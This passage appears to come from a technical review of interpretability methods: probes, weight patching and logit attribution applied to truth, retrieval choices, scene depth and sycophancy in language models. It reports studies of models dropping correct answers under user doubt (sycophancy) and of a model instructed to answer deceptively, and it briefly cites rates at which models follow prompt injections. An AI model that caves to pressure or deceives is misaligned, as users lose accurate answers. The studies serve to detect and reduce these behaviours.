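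To find a direction for this choice, Assefa and Cho averaged the residual stream at the input to layer 13 over the tokens where the model stated its answer. The direction $d$ is the average for answers from Document 2 minus the average for answers from Document 1. On new questions, projection onto $d$ separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.994. The projection still tracked the chosen document when they swapped the order of the documents.

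The direction also affects the choice. The model normally took 51.5% of its answers from Document 2. Adding the direction to the stream raised that share to 74.7%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 32.2%. A random direction left the share between 51.0% and 52.3%. But the direction comes from a running total, so these results don't show which components wrote along it.

Assefa and Cho looked for these components among the MLP neurons. They first measured how large each neuron's write was relative to the whole MLP write in its layer:

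$$c_{l,k} = \frac{|n_{l,k}|\,\lVert v_{l,k}\rVert}{\lVert m_l\rVert},$$

where $n_{l,k}$ is the neuron's activation and $v_{l,k}$ its output vector. A classifier then used these sizes to predict which document the model would follow, with a penalty that made it rely on few neurons. It repeatedly chose about 156, mostly in layers 11 to 14.

Since $c_{l,k}$ ignores the direction of a write, Assefa and Cho needed a second test. They summed $n_{l,k}\,(d \cdot v_{l,k})$ over the selected neurons upstream of the layer-13 reading. On 592 answers, this sum separated the two choices with an AUC of 0.934, and its mean was 0.0365 higher for Document 2 than for Document 1. They repeated the test with 100 random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer. Two random sets matched or beat the AUC of the selected neurons, but none matched the gap of 0.0365.

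In this small measured example, a bounded score separates less well than an unbounded one. AUC ignores the size of the gap, so a set can have a high AUC even if its writes are too small to matter.

The difference between two random sets and none is slight, and the selection method may have made a gap more likely. It selected neurons whose relative write size predicted the choice, which probably excluded many neurons with very small writes. Random sets matched for write size as well as layer would be a fairer comparison. To express 0.0365 as a share of the decision, one would also have to divide it by the full gap between the two groups in the layer-13 stream.

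The same problem affects the breakdown by layer. The selected neurons reached AUCs of 0.923 in layer 3, 0.872 in layer 7, 0.761 in layer 11 and 0.827 in layer 12. Layer 3's AUC is almost as high as the whole set's 0.934, but the layer could still have written only a small part of the gap. The gaps can show how much each layer contributed because, unlike AUCs, they add up across layers.

There is little evidence that these neurons cause the choice. In an early test, changing the stream along the sparse set's direction left the model's behaviour almost unchanged. Assefa and Cho therefore use the neurons to locate the signal and the full layer-13 direction to steer the model. The preference also seems to begin before the neurons' signal appears. On 30 questions, a logit-lens preference for one answer's first token appeared at a median depth of 4.5 layers, while the neurons' signal appeared at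 layer 11. The measurements come from the answer's own tokens, so some of the neurons may only be responding to what the model has already written.

Attention seems to supply some of the signal. In a preliminary test on 14 pairs of prompts, patching one head in layer 11 restored about 65% of the selected neurons' state in that layer. The neuron results were similar in Gemma 3 1B, where a set of 56 neurons reached an AUC of 0.974, compared with an average of 0.546 for 20 random sets. Neither model's results identify a single neuron or block that writes the choice.

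### Computing a behaviour or passing it on

A component can make a large write because it computes something new or because it passes on what earlier components supplied. Activation patching doesn't separate these cases, since the activation it copies already depends on the earlier components. In *Weight Patching* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate them by copying weights instead of activations.

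They gave the same text to a base model and its instruction-tuned version, and replaced one component's weights in the base model with those from the tuned model. The tasks involved simple constraints, such as writing in capital letters or avoiding commas. They estimated a direction for the instruction from the tuned model's residual stream with and without the instruction in the prompt. A component's score is the fraction of the gap between the two models along this direction that closes when its weights are replaced.

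Comparing the two kinds of patching algebraically shows what the method isolates. Let $g_b$ and $g_t$ be what a component computes with its base and tuned weights, and let $x_b$ and $x_t$ be its inputs in the two models. The difference between its writes is

$$g_t(x_t) - g_b(x_b) = \underbrace{g_t(x_b) - g_b(x_b)}_{\text{new weights}} + \underbrace{g_t(x_t) - g_t(x_b)}_{\text{new input}} .$$

Copying a component's activation from the tuned model into the base model inserts the whole difference. Copying its weights inserts only the new-weights term, because the component still receives the base model's input. A head that tuning didn't change can therefore score highly with activation patching but scores zero with weight patching.

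On the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching mostly selected heads in the middle layers, while weight patching favoured neurons in earlier layers. Ablating a few of the selected heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Ablating the early neurons reduced performance more, and restoring them recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons help to form the instruction signal, the middle heads collect it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into output.

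They also traced which neurons supply the 20 highest-ranked heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the overlap between these neurons and those found by weight patching averaged 35% across six tasks. This supports a link between the two groups, but the tests aren't independent, because the tracing method and the method for screening neurons before weight patching both multiply weight changes by gradients.

The split between new weights and new input can also misclassify a component. Suppose a component multiplies its input by 1 in the base model and by 3 in the tuned one, while its input changes from 0 to 2. Its write rises from 0 to 6. With the old weight it would have risen only to 2, so the new weight adds the other 4. But weight patching gives $3 \times 0 - 1 \times 0 = 0$, and the component looks as if it only passed on its input. This error should be larger in later layers, whose inputs have had more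 chance to change, so some of the preference for early components may come from the method.

The choice of weights could further bias the comparison. Sun and colleagues replaced all of a neuron's input and output weights, but only a head's query and output matrices, because several heads can share the same keys and values. A head whose tuned behaviour depends on new keys or values could therefore score too low. Sun and colleagues also restricted the analysis to six tasks for which they could find a reliable direction, and they describe the early neurons only as candidate sources.

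Even among those neurons, no single one accounted for the behaviour. Removing a relatively small group made it collapse abruptly, as one would expect if many small writes together keep a total above a threshold.

Weight patching could help with the unresolved layers in Qwen3-4B. Under identical prompts, the base version followed 65% of the injections, compared with 28% for the tuned version. An experiment could copy the weights of each block in layers 17 to 24 from the tuned model into the base model and measure the change in the score for a refusal. This would show which blocks increase resistance even when their inputs come from the base model. Finding blocks that work only in combination would require copying them in groups.

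## Reading truth, flattery and depth with probes

A probe on the residual stream can stay accurate for many layers after the one that supplied the information, because every later state still contains that layer's write. Say one write separates true statements from false ones by 2 units along some direction, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. If both groups follow a normal distribution, the AUC depends only on the gap divided by that spread, a ratio called $d'$:

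$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d' = 2$, the AUC is 0.92. Now let ten more layers add writes that have nothing to do with truth, each with an independent spread of 0.2 along the same direction. The total spread grows to $\sqrt{1 + 10 \times 0.04} = 1.18$, $d'$ falls to 1.69 and the AUC to 0.88. The probe still looks good ten layers later, although none of those layers wrote anything about truth. Researchers usually train a new probe at every layer, which can turn away from the noisiest directions and lose even less.

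### Discounting what a layer inherited

The most direct remedy is to subtract the old stream and probe only each layer's update, $h_l - h_{l-1} = a_l + m_l$. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, using four-word sequences that follow a pattern such as ABBA. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" share a pattern but no words, so a probe trained on one vocabulary and tested on the other can't succeed by recognising words. The probes identified the pattern best from the updates of middle layers. Over roughly the same range, probes for the visible word became less accurate.

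Probing a layer's update, instead of the running total, excludes only the information carried forward by addition. A layer can also copy a pattern from its input into its update, where the probe can still detect it. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of a write, so a weak copy can score as well as the original. The update also combines the attention and MLP writes, so the score doesn't show which of them wrote the pattern.

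Another remedy is to keep the probe on the residual stream but pick the layer differently. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* that the most accurate layer may only be retaining information from many layers earlier. Among layers whose accuracy is within 2–8% of the best, they choose the one where the average probe score of positive examples rises most steeply. In Gemma-2-2B, this gives layer 14 for truthfulness, 15 for multi-step reasoning, 21 for sentiment and 22 for toxicity.

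The toxicity result shows a weakness of the rule. Palit and colleagues also traced which features of the MLP blocks push a prompt towards the probe direction, and two features in the first layer accounted for most of the signal. One responds to insults about a person's intelligence and the other to expletives and slurs. If the evidence enters at the first layer, the model may detect toxic language before layer 22, where the score rises most steeply.

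The rule also uses the average score of one class instead of the gap between the two classes, so a write that raises every prompt's score equally can look like the formation of a concept. The scores do contain such offsets. At the layer chosen for reasoning, the probe was 87.6% accurate, yet every prompt in the later ablation test had a negative score. In Llama-3.2-1B, the rule picked layer 1 for truthfulness, where the probe was only 55.2% accurate. Dividing the gap between the class averages by the spread within each class would remove the shared offset and the effect of a growing residual stream.

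As supporting evidence, Palit and colleagues check that the set of features behind the probe score is stable from one layer to the next. They measure overlap as the number of features that two neighbouring layers share, divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap starts low, reaches about 0.9 between layers 8 and 12, and stays there. But neighbouring sets overlap by construction, as neighbouring states of the stream do. If each layer added the same number of features and none dropped out, the overlap at layer $l$ would be $(l-1)/l$, which is 0.9 at layer 10. Stability is therefore weak evidence that a concept has finished forming, and because it holds from layer 12 to the end, it does little to narrow the choice of layer.

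### Truth in fourteen small models

Probing the attention write and the MLP write separately shows how readable each one is. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, did this in fourteen models from six families, none larger than about 3 billion parameters. The main dataset is 250 sentence pairs from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements. The sentences in each pair differ by one content word, which makes one true and the other false, as in "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet."

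Vicidomini measures every vector at the final full stop. Because that token is the same in both sentences, its embedding contains no information about which one is true, and the AUC starts at exactly 0.500. Without the full stop, the last token would be "star" or "planet", and a probe could partly rely on the word itself. Measuring at the full stop also means that the first difference between the vectors has to come from attention. Some of the computation that distinguishes the true sentence from the false one may already have happened at the content word.

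To find a truth direction, Vicidomini subtracts the false sentence's vector from the true one's in each pair and takes the direction that accounts for most of the squared length of these differences. Swapping "true" and "false" within a pair only reverses the sign of its difference, which leaves the direction unchanged. The method therefore needs labels to construct the pairs and to decide which end of the direction means "true", but not to find the direction. Vicidomini computes AUCs on pairs held out from the fit.

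Before interpreting any write, the code checks that the two recorded writes add up to the layer's change:

$$\frac{\lVert (a_l + m_l) - (h_l - h_{l-1}) \rVert}{\lVert h_l - h_{l-1} \rVert} \approx 0 .$$

The median error was about $10^{-7}$. The median is safer than the maximum because the ratio becomes very large when a layer changes almost nothing. The check needs 32-bit arithmetic, since subtracting two large, nearly equal vectors at lower precision leaves mostly rounding error. It also caught a mistake that would have meant probing vectors the model never added to the stream. Gemma-2 normalises each block's output once more before adding it. Recording the output before that step gave a median error of 0.94, and recording it afterwards reduced the error to $8 \times 10^{-8}$.

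The first three columns of AUCs below are for the stream, the attention write and the MLP write, each with its own single fitted direction, at the layer where the stream is most readable. The last column is for an ordinary linear probe, which can use every dimension of the stream.

| Model | Stream | Attention write | MLP write | Stream, full probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.742 | 0.762 |
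| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.792 | 0.845 | 0.734 | 0.854 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.829 | 0.868 | 0.848 | 0.882 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.821 | 0.772 | 0.831 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.776 | 0.895 | 0.815 | 0.875 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.612 | 0.674 | 0.613 | 0.644 |
| Phi-2 | 0.691 | 0.822 | 0.716 | 0.759 |

In all fourteen models, the attention write has a higher AUC than both the MLP write and the stream. The MLP write's AUC is at least as high as the stream's in every model except Qwen2.5-1.5B.

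### How a part can be easier to read than the sum

Truth is easier to read from the attention write than from the whole stream, even though the stream includes that write, because the rest of the stream adds variation unrelated to truth. Suppose the attention write separates true from false by 1.5 units with a spread of 1, which gives an AUC of 0.86. If everything else in the stream adds no gap but has an independent spread of 1.5 in the same direction, the truth signal is still there, with the same gap of 1.5, but the spread grows to $\sqrt{1 + 2.25} = 1.80$ and the AUC drops to 0.72.

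The last column of the table supports this explanation. Averaged over the fourteen models, the single direction scores 0.749 on the stream and 0.836 on the attention write, while the full probe scores 0.828 on the stream. A full probe can combine dimensions so that much of the unrelated variation cancels. The attention write's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from being readable with one direction, rather than from containing information missing from the stream.

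The three single-direction AUCs can't be read as shares of a decision. Each is measured along a different direction, so truth may be easy to read from the attention write along a direction that contributes little to the stream's truth direction. AUC also doesn't measure the size of a write. Vicidomini says attention "appears to carry the truth signal most strongly" through the middle layers, but calls this interpretation "not yet causal".

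The same paper does include interventions, but they test the three layers after the peak. Vicidomini set all the MLP writes or all the attention writes in those layers to zero at every position, then fitted a new direction to the resulting stream:

| Model | Before the three layers | After, unmodified | After, no attention writes | After, no MLP writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.793 | 0.712 | 0.708 | 0.815 |
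| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.785 | 0.740 | 0.593 | 0.847 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.748 | 0.574 | 0.536 | 0.785 |

Removing the MLP writes made truth easier to read in all nine models tested, while removing the attention writes usually made it harder. This suggests that after the peak, attention continues to supply truth information and MLP writes obscure it. The results don't show which blocks built the signal before the peak. They also don't show whether the model says true things, because they only measure how easily truth can be read from the stream.

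The MLP writes don't work mainly by cancelling truth along the original direction. When Vicidomini removed only the part of an MLP write along that direction, readability rose in 17 of 18 tests, but by an average of 0.014. Removing a random direction instead changed almost nothing. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the recovery from removing whole MLP writes falls from 0.815 to 0.757 when measured along the original direction, so part of the recovery lies outside that direction.

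### A direction that contains the write it measures

Scoring all the writes along one shared direction would make them comparable, but a direction fitted to the stream after a block already includes that block's write. Let $\Delta g$ be the average difference between true and false sentences just before an MLP block writes, and $\Delta m$ the difference in its write. A direction fitted afterwards points roughly along $\Delta g + \Delta m$. Up to a positive factor, the write's own score along it is

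$$\Delta m \cdot (\Delta g + \Delta m) = \Delta m \cdot \Delta g + \lVert \Delta m \rVert^2 .$$

The second term can't be negative. If $\Delta m \cdot \Delta g = -0.4$ and $\lVert \Delta m \rVert^2 = 1$, the block scores +0.6 even though its output opposed the signal already there.

Vicidomini found this reversal in real models. In block 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the MLP write has a $d'$ of +0.57 along the direction fitted after the block, but −0.41 along the direction fitted just before the write. In an earlier version of the analysis, MLP blocks wrote towards truth at the peak layer and against it one layer later. When Vicidomini fitted the direction at other layers, the change of sign moved with the fitting layer, so it was not specific to the peak.

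Attention still scores higher than the MLP in the corrected comparison. However, a direction fitted between the two blocks comes from a stream that already includes the attention write but not the MLP write, so attention's $d'$ of +1.31 in block 15 is probably too high. Directions fitted at earlier layers are better evidence because the stream there contains neither write. Along these directions, attention still mostly writes towards truth and MLP blocks mostly write against it in the dense models. The same bias affects component scores along any direction taken from a stream that already contains the components, including the refusal direction.

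### Sycophancy and individual heads

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied one form of it in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The model answers a factual question correctly, the user replies with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model switches to a wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often invite common misconceptions, Gemma abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers in this way and Llama abandoned 51.7%.

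Genadi and colleagues used probes to distinguish sycophantic from steadfast examples in Gemma. A probe on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and one on MLP outputs reached 97.3% around layer 10. Both were already accurate in early layers. In the paper's example pair, the conversations are identical until the model's second reply, which either begins with an apology or stands by the answer, so a probe with access to that reply could get a high score from its wording. When the researchers probed attention heads one at a time, only a sparse set had high accuracy, mostly in the middle layers.

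They then steered the models away from sycophancy by shifting activations along each probe's direction. The table shows how often the second answer was correct:

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 48.1% | 48.2% |
| Selected heads | 53.6% | 49.3% |
| MLP output | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| MLP output, random direction | 45.1% | 42.0% |
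| Residual stream | 46.9% | 39.0% |

Steering the heads worked best in both models, although in Llama it beat a simple instruction by only about one point. The MLP results show most clearly that an accurate probe may not give a useful steering direction. In Gemma, an MLP probe with 97.3% accuracy gave a direction that made the second answers slightly worse, and in both models a random direction did better than the MLP probe's direction.

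Steering the heads reduced the rate of sycophantic switches to 34.4% in Gemma and 25.0% in Llama. Combining these rates with the accuracy of the first answers gives the share of all questions that each model answered correctly both times. In Llama, this share rose from about 25% to 38%, which accounts for the whole gain in second-answer accuracy. In Gemma, it rose from about 31% to 36%, less than half of the 11-point gain. The rest came from questions where the first answer was wrong and the second was right. Steering in Gemma therefore improved second answers in general more than it increased resistance to pressure.

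Genadi and colleagues also searched over how many heads to steer and how strongly. When they steered the residual stream or an MLP block, they usually changed one layer, and changing several MLP layers in Llama reduced accuracy. The comparison is good evidence that heads are a practical place to intervene in these two models, but it doesn't show that the heads write the decision to give in. The selected heads attend strongly to the user's expression of doubt, so they may supply that information to later blocks that choose the answer.

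### Scene depth in a vision-language model

Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026), in *From Recovery to Drop-off*, added up the writes of one kind of block and compared their sum with the whole stream. They studied two 36-layer models: Molmo2-ER, which takes images and text, and MolmoAct2-LIBERO, a version trained further to control a robot. At each layer, they used a small network to predict the distance to every point in the scene from the vectors at the image tokens. Its score is the share of pixels where the predicted distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the value from a separate depth-estimation model.

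In the base model, the stream scored between 0.66 and 0.76, depending on the layer. The sum of all MLP writes so far,

$$M_l = \sum_{k=1}^{l} m_k ,$$

scored about 0.80 to 0.84 for most of the network. The two curves met only in the final layers. A simple linear probe gave the same ordering, so the result doesn't depend on the more flexible network.

Hackett and colleagues suspect that large vectors from the image and text embeddings hide the depth signal in the stream. The stream is 100 to 1,000 times as long as a single MLP write over the first two-thirds of the layers, and still about ten times as long in the last layers. They caution that the higher score doesn't mean MLP writes hold more information than the full state.

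The embeddings' length alone can't explain the gap, though, because a probe could subtract a large vector as a constant if it were the same at every image token. The embeddings interfere only if they vary between tokens in directions that overlap with depth. Probing $h_l - h_0$, the stream without its embedding, would test whether they do. If the embedding is the problem, the probe's score should rise to about the level of $M_l$. If it doesn't, attention writes are probably interfering too.

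Because $M_l$ is also a running total, the comparison shows which kind of block carries readable depth information but not which layer supplied it. The late layers are easier to interpret because the robot-control model's score for $M_l$ drops from about 0.68 to 0.38 there. The same model's stream score falls by 0.123 over the last eight layers, to 0.506, while the base model's rises.

To find the cause of the late drop, Hackett and colleagues removed writes from three layers at a time and trained a new probe on the final state. Deleting the last three MLP writes in the robot-control model raised the score from 0.506 to 0.584, recovering 63% of the drop. Deleting the attention writes in the same layers raised it by 0.031, and deleting the base model's last three MLP writes raised it by 0.015. These results support the view that late MLP writes interfere with the depth signal and are the main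 cause of the drop, but the study covers one pair of models and used one random seed for these probes. The higher scores show that depth becomes easier to decode, but they don't show that the robot would act on it more successfully.

### Where the whole stream works better

Single writes are not always the best features for a probe. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) tested 16 language models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters on questions accompanied by five retrieved documents. Before the model replies, their classifier predicts whether the documents contain one answer, no answer or conflicting answers. The researchers replaced real names with invented ones so that the models couldn't answer from memory.

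Whole hidden states gave the best classifier in almost every model, followed by the output of a single MLP block and then by attention features. The only exception Huq and colleagues discuss is the base version of OLMo-2-1B, where MLP outputs did slightly better. Hidden states did better in its three post-trained versions. With the best layer for each model, accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91, while prompting the models to report missing or conflicting evidence often gave accuracy near the chance level of 0.33.

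They attribute this to the hidden state combining what the attention and MLP blocks have written, while an MLP output contains only one branch. Inherited information helps here, although it makes it harder to find the layer that wrote something. One layer may encode that a document contains an answer, and another that a second document disagrees. A classifier on the stream can use both, whereas a probe on either layer's write would miss what the other wrote.

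The result conflicts less with the truth study than it appears to. Huq and colleagues used full linear classifiers, which can filter out much of the unrelated variation that hurts a single direction. They also used seven numbers per layer as attention features, such as the largest share of attention on any document, instead of probing attention writes. These numbers describe where the model attends but not what it copies.

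A good detector therefore needs the vector that makes a property easiest to predict, wherever the information came from. But locating the source requires excluding everything that earlier layers supplied, even if the resulting probe is less accurate. The best layer in a probe sweep shows only where the property is easiest to detect.

### Do the features behind a probe drive the answer?

A probe direction can also be accurate without pointing to the parts of the state that affect behaviour. Palit and colleagues tested this by removing features that mattered for their probes but not for the next token. In Gemma-2-2B, this cut the toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing features that mattered only for the next token changed it every time and left the score at 101.8. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the probe's own features changed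 the next token on 25% of prompts. But checking only the next token is a limited test, because many of the ways a model could use a concept would show up only later in the reply.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a task where the next token is the decision. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False", and took a published truth probe with direction $w$ at layer 20. They then split the stream into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that approximates each state as a sum of fixed vectors $d_i$ with varying activations $f_i$. Only a few of its 16,384 features are active at once. The probe's reading becomes

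$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i),$$

apart from a constant.

They ranked the features by $|w \cdot d_i|$, which measures how closely a feature's vector matches the probe, and separately by how strongly a small change in $f_i$ would affect the logit difference between "True" and "False". The top 100 features on each list had 12 in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. The lists are therefore related, but most of the features that best match the probe are not the ones the answer is most sensitive to.

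Removing features from the stream confirmed the difference. Removing 16 features shared by the two rankings changed the answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 shared features changed it on 27%. Removing probe-only features changed about 6% of answers, and removing random ones changed 1%. The probe's reading shifted more for the probe-only set than for the shared one, by 24% compared with 5%. The shared features' larger effect on the answer is partly due to how they were selected, since the researchers chose them for their influence on the logit difference. The advantage was also smaller on statements not used in the ranking, at 12.2% against 8.5%.

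Part of the mismatch comes from ignoring activations. A feature can match the probe's direction perfectly and still contribute little because it is rarely active, just as an MLP neuron's share of a logit depends on both its output vector and its activation. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features using activations as well as direction, removing them changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 that best matched the probe by direction alone. Probe directions can therefore help find features that affect behaviour, but only if the researcher also measures their activations and tests them by intervention.

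Changing the answer also did not make the model more truthful. In one test on 800 statements, removing shared features changed "True" to "False" 86 times and "False" to "True" 4 times, whatever the correct answer was. The features seem to push the model towards saying "True" rather than represent whether a statement is true. The autoencoder splits up the accumulated stream at layer 20, so the test doesn't show which earlier blocks wrote these features.

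## When component scores mislead: erased, compensated and rescaled writes

A component's direct score is its exact term in the final sum, but a component with a large score may have had almost no influence on the answer. Later components can cancel its write by writing the opposite vector. Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that some components do this as a form of memory management. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the components that write to it have combined, so clearing old writes would make room for new ones.

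### A head whose write disappears

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model trained on web text and Python code. To follow a write $b$ through the network, they used the projection ratio

$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2},$$

where $a$ is either the stream at some point or another component's write. If the stream consists of $b$ plus vectors at right angles to it, the ratio is 1. If nothing along $b$ is left, it is 0. A component that writes $-0.3b$ has a ratio of −0.3. The stream's ratio is a running total with $b/\lVert b \rVert^2$ as its readout direction, so the ratios of the embedding and the individual writes add up to it.

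Across 300 samples of training text, the most striking component was L0H2, head 2 of layer 0 (counting from zero). The stream's ratio rises to about 1 when L0H2 writes, stays there through layer 1, and falls to 0.12 after the attention block in layer 2. Six of that block's eight heads write against L0H2 and together remove a median of 90.7% of its output. The share removed ranges from 70% to 113% in the middle half of the cases, so the six heads sometimes remove more than L0H2 wrote.

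Even if a head wrote the same vector on every input, that vector could point away from L0H2's write by coincidence. To check whether the six heads respond to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's write from the input these heads copy from, but left their attention patterns unchanged. The ratio after the attention block was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the erasure depends on the heads reading the write. The ratio still fell after this block in the patched run, which suggests that later components also help to erase the write.

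Both the write and its removal get direct scores. Suppose L0H2 adds 1.0 to one token's lead over another, and the six heads respond by together writing −0.9 times the same vector. The decomposition lists +1.0 and −0.9, which correctly sum to 0.1. But a ranking by size would put L0H2 near the top, and a reader might think the six heads are working against the answer rather than erasing L0H2's write. The running total is easier to interpret here because it rises by 1.0 in layer 0 and falls by 0.9 in layer 2, which shows that little of the early rise survived.

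Janiak and colleagues found this cancellation in the scores for the model's two most likely next tokens, at every position in 30 samples. L0H2's score and the combined score of the erasing heads correlated at −0.70. The slope of the fitted line was −0.61, so on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. This comparison includes only the part of the erasing heads' output that depends on L0H2. In an earlier version of the analysis, which used their whole output, the correlation was only −0.16, possibly because the heads also do unrelated work. The ordinary scores might therefore not show this cancellation.

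To show how the scores can mislead, Janiak and colleagues wrote four prompts whose correct continuations happen to align with L0H2's output. One is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model ranks " bottom" above " top" by 1.07, and L0H2 gets a substantial score for that lead. Replacing L0H2's input with 300 unrelated texts barely changed its score, but the same replacement strongly affected the scores of four other high-scoring heads.

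L0H2 therefore writes in favour of " bottom" equally whether " bottom" or " top" is correct, so even without erasure it couldn't explain why the model chose " bottom" for the cupboard sentence. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, because constant preferences tend to cancel in the average, as they do with the paired sentences in the name task.

Their detailed evidence covers one head in one small model. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports a related pattern in a twelve-layer model built like GPT-2 small, where the bottom two layers erase the input token's own vector. The cancellation that Nguyễn suspected in Gemma-2B's first attention block would be another example.

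### Scores that stay the same without the task

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, found another set of components whose high scores don't depend on the task. Their method starts from direct logit attribution and passes each component's score back to the components that supplied its input, layer by layer, until it reaches the embeddings. On the name task in GPT-2 small, it recovered known connections. For example, among attention heads above layer 0, the S-Inhibition heads ranked first as inputs to the Name Movers' queries.

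Some of these rankings got worse when Chen and colleagues included layer 0. They repeated the analysis on control prompts with three different names, which remove the task because no name repeats. On these prompts, components of the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while layer-0 components appeared almost as often as before. Chen and colleagues suggest that the layer-0 components act like a bias term, which adds the same amount on every prompt.

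A component can behave this way and still be essential, as the first MLP block in GPT-2 small is on the name task. The control prompts separate what is specific to the task from what the model may need for any text. Chen and colleagues couldn't run the same check on a task in which GPT-2 has to choose a larger number, because they had no matching control prompts.

### Erasure and backup look alike in an ablation

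If a researcher removed L0H2, the heads that erase its write would have much less to remove, so the final total would change by much less than L0H2's score. The backup heads in the name task also make ablation effects small, but they do so by writing more once the Name Movers are gone. In simplified numbers:

| | Erasure | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's direct score | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Later heads, intact model | −0.9 | 0 |
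| Total, intact model | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Later heads, writer removed | 0 | +0.9 |
| Total, writer removed | 0 | 0.9 |
| Ablation effect | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The writer has the same direct score and ablation effect in both columns. But with backup, it supplied the model's whole lead of 1.0, while with erasure, almost none of its write reached the logits. Scores from the intact run can distinguish the two cases because they include the erasing heads' −0.9, but they can't show a backup head that hasn't yet responded to an ablation, so finding one requires an intervention.

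McGrath and colleagues (2023) and Rushing and Nanda (2024) reported that later components often compensate when a researcher removes an earlier one, which is called self-repair. Oskin measured how much self-repair might make components' direct scores differ from the effect of removing them. In the twelve-layer model, he removed the 4, 16 or 64 components with the highest direct scores at the position being predicted. The predicted token's logit fell by 42%, 50% and 47% of the sum of their scores, respectively, so direct attribution overstated the effect of removal by a factor of 2.0 to 2.4.

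Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair, but some of it may come from the final normalisation. Removing writes usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number. This raises a positive logit even if no other component's output changes. In this model, the predicted token's logit was about 12.3, so a 5% drop in the normalisation scale would add 0.65 to it. Repeating the removal with all other writes held at their original values would separate the two effects.

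Direct scores are also biased towards late layers, because they leave out indirect effects. The later half of the network received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half, but removing the 16 highest-scoring components in each half had similar effects, changing 32% of predictions for the later half and 29% for the earlier half.

### Writes that change the length of the stream

The final normalisation can make a component's effect differ from its score even when no other component reacts. Suppose the stream has length 1 and gives the leading token a logit 4 higher than its rival's. The last MLP block adds a vector of length 0.75, at right angles to the stream and to every token's readout direction, so its score is zero for every token. But the stream's length grows to $\sqrt{1 + 0.75^2} = 1.25$, and normalisation shrinks the logit difference to $4/1.25 = 3.2$. If these two tokens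 are the only options, the leading token's probability falls from 98.2% to 96.1%.

This write has a direct score of zero for every token. It makes the model less confident without changing the order of the tokens. In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues studied MLP neurons that work roughly this way, called entropy neurons. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. A search for components that write a particular answer would miss these neurons, even though they can greatly affect measurements based on probabilities.

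A write in the same direction as the stream causes the opposite error. If it makes the stream 25% longer, the difference before normalisation rises from 4 to 5, and dividing by 1.25 gives 4 again. The normalised difference is unchanged, but at the frozen scale the write scores $1/1.25 = 0.8$.

*READ* corrects for this in VideoMamba, a video classifier. Like Falcon-Mamba, it is a state-space model, with a residual stream but a recurrent state instead of attention. The method replaces the classifier's fixed direction with the direction in which a small change to the stream would most increase the logit. This direction is always at right angles to the stream, so a write that only lengthens the stream gets no credit. The correction removes a component of the original readout direction that is 32% to 44% as long as that direction.

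A direction measured only at the final state would be inaccurate, because the writes are large. The median block moves VideoMamba's stream by 23.8% of its length, and the first block moves it by 97%. READ therefore averages the direction over the path from the stream before a block to the stream after it:

$$g_l = \int_0^1 \nabla D(h_{l-1} + s\,m_l)\,ds .$$

Here $D(h)$ is the normalised logit that the classifier would read from state $h$, $\nabla D$ is its gradient, and $m_l$ is the block's whole write. The same formula works if $D$ is a logit difference. In the two examples, it gives the following scores:

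| Write | Difference before | Difference after | Frozen score | Path-averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length 0.75, at right angles | 4 | 3.2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Length 0.25, along the stream | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 |

The last column equals the change in the difference because

$$g_l \cdot m_l = D(h_{l-1} + m_l) - D(h_{l-1}).$$

For a whole block, the corrected score therefore equals the step in a logit-lens curve. Writing it as a dot product lets a researcher split the step among the block's parts. READ does this for the video tokens that contributed to each block's output.

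The correction also shares the refusal scores' rescaling problem, so it can credit a late block for enlarging earlier writes. The formula doesn't depend on the recurrent state, so it should also work for transformers that normalise the stream before the unembedding, but READ tested it only on VideoMamba.

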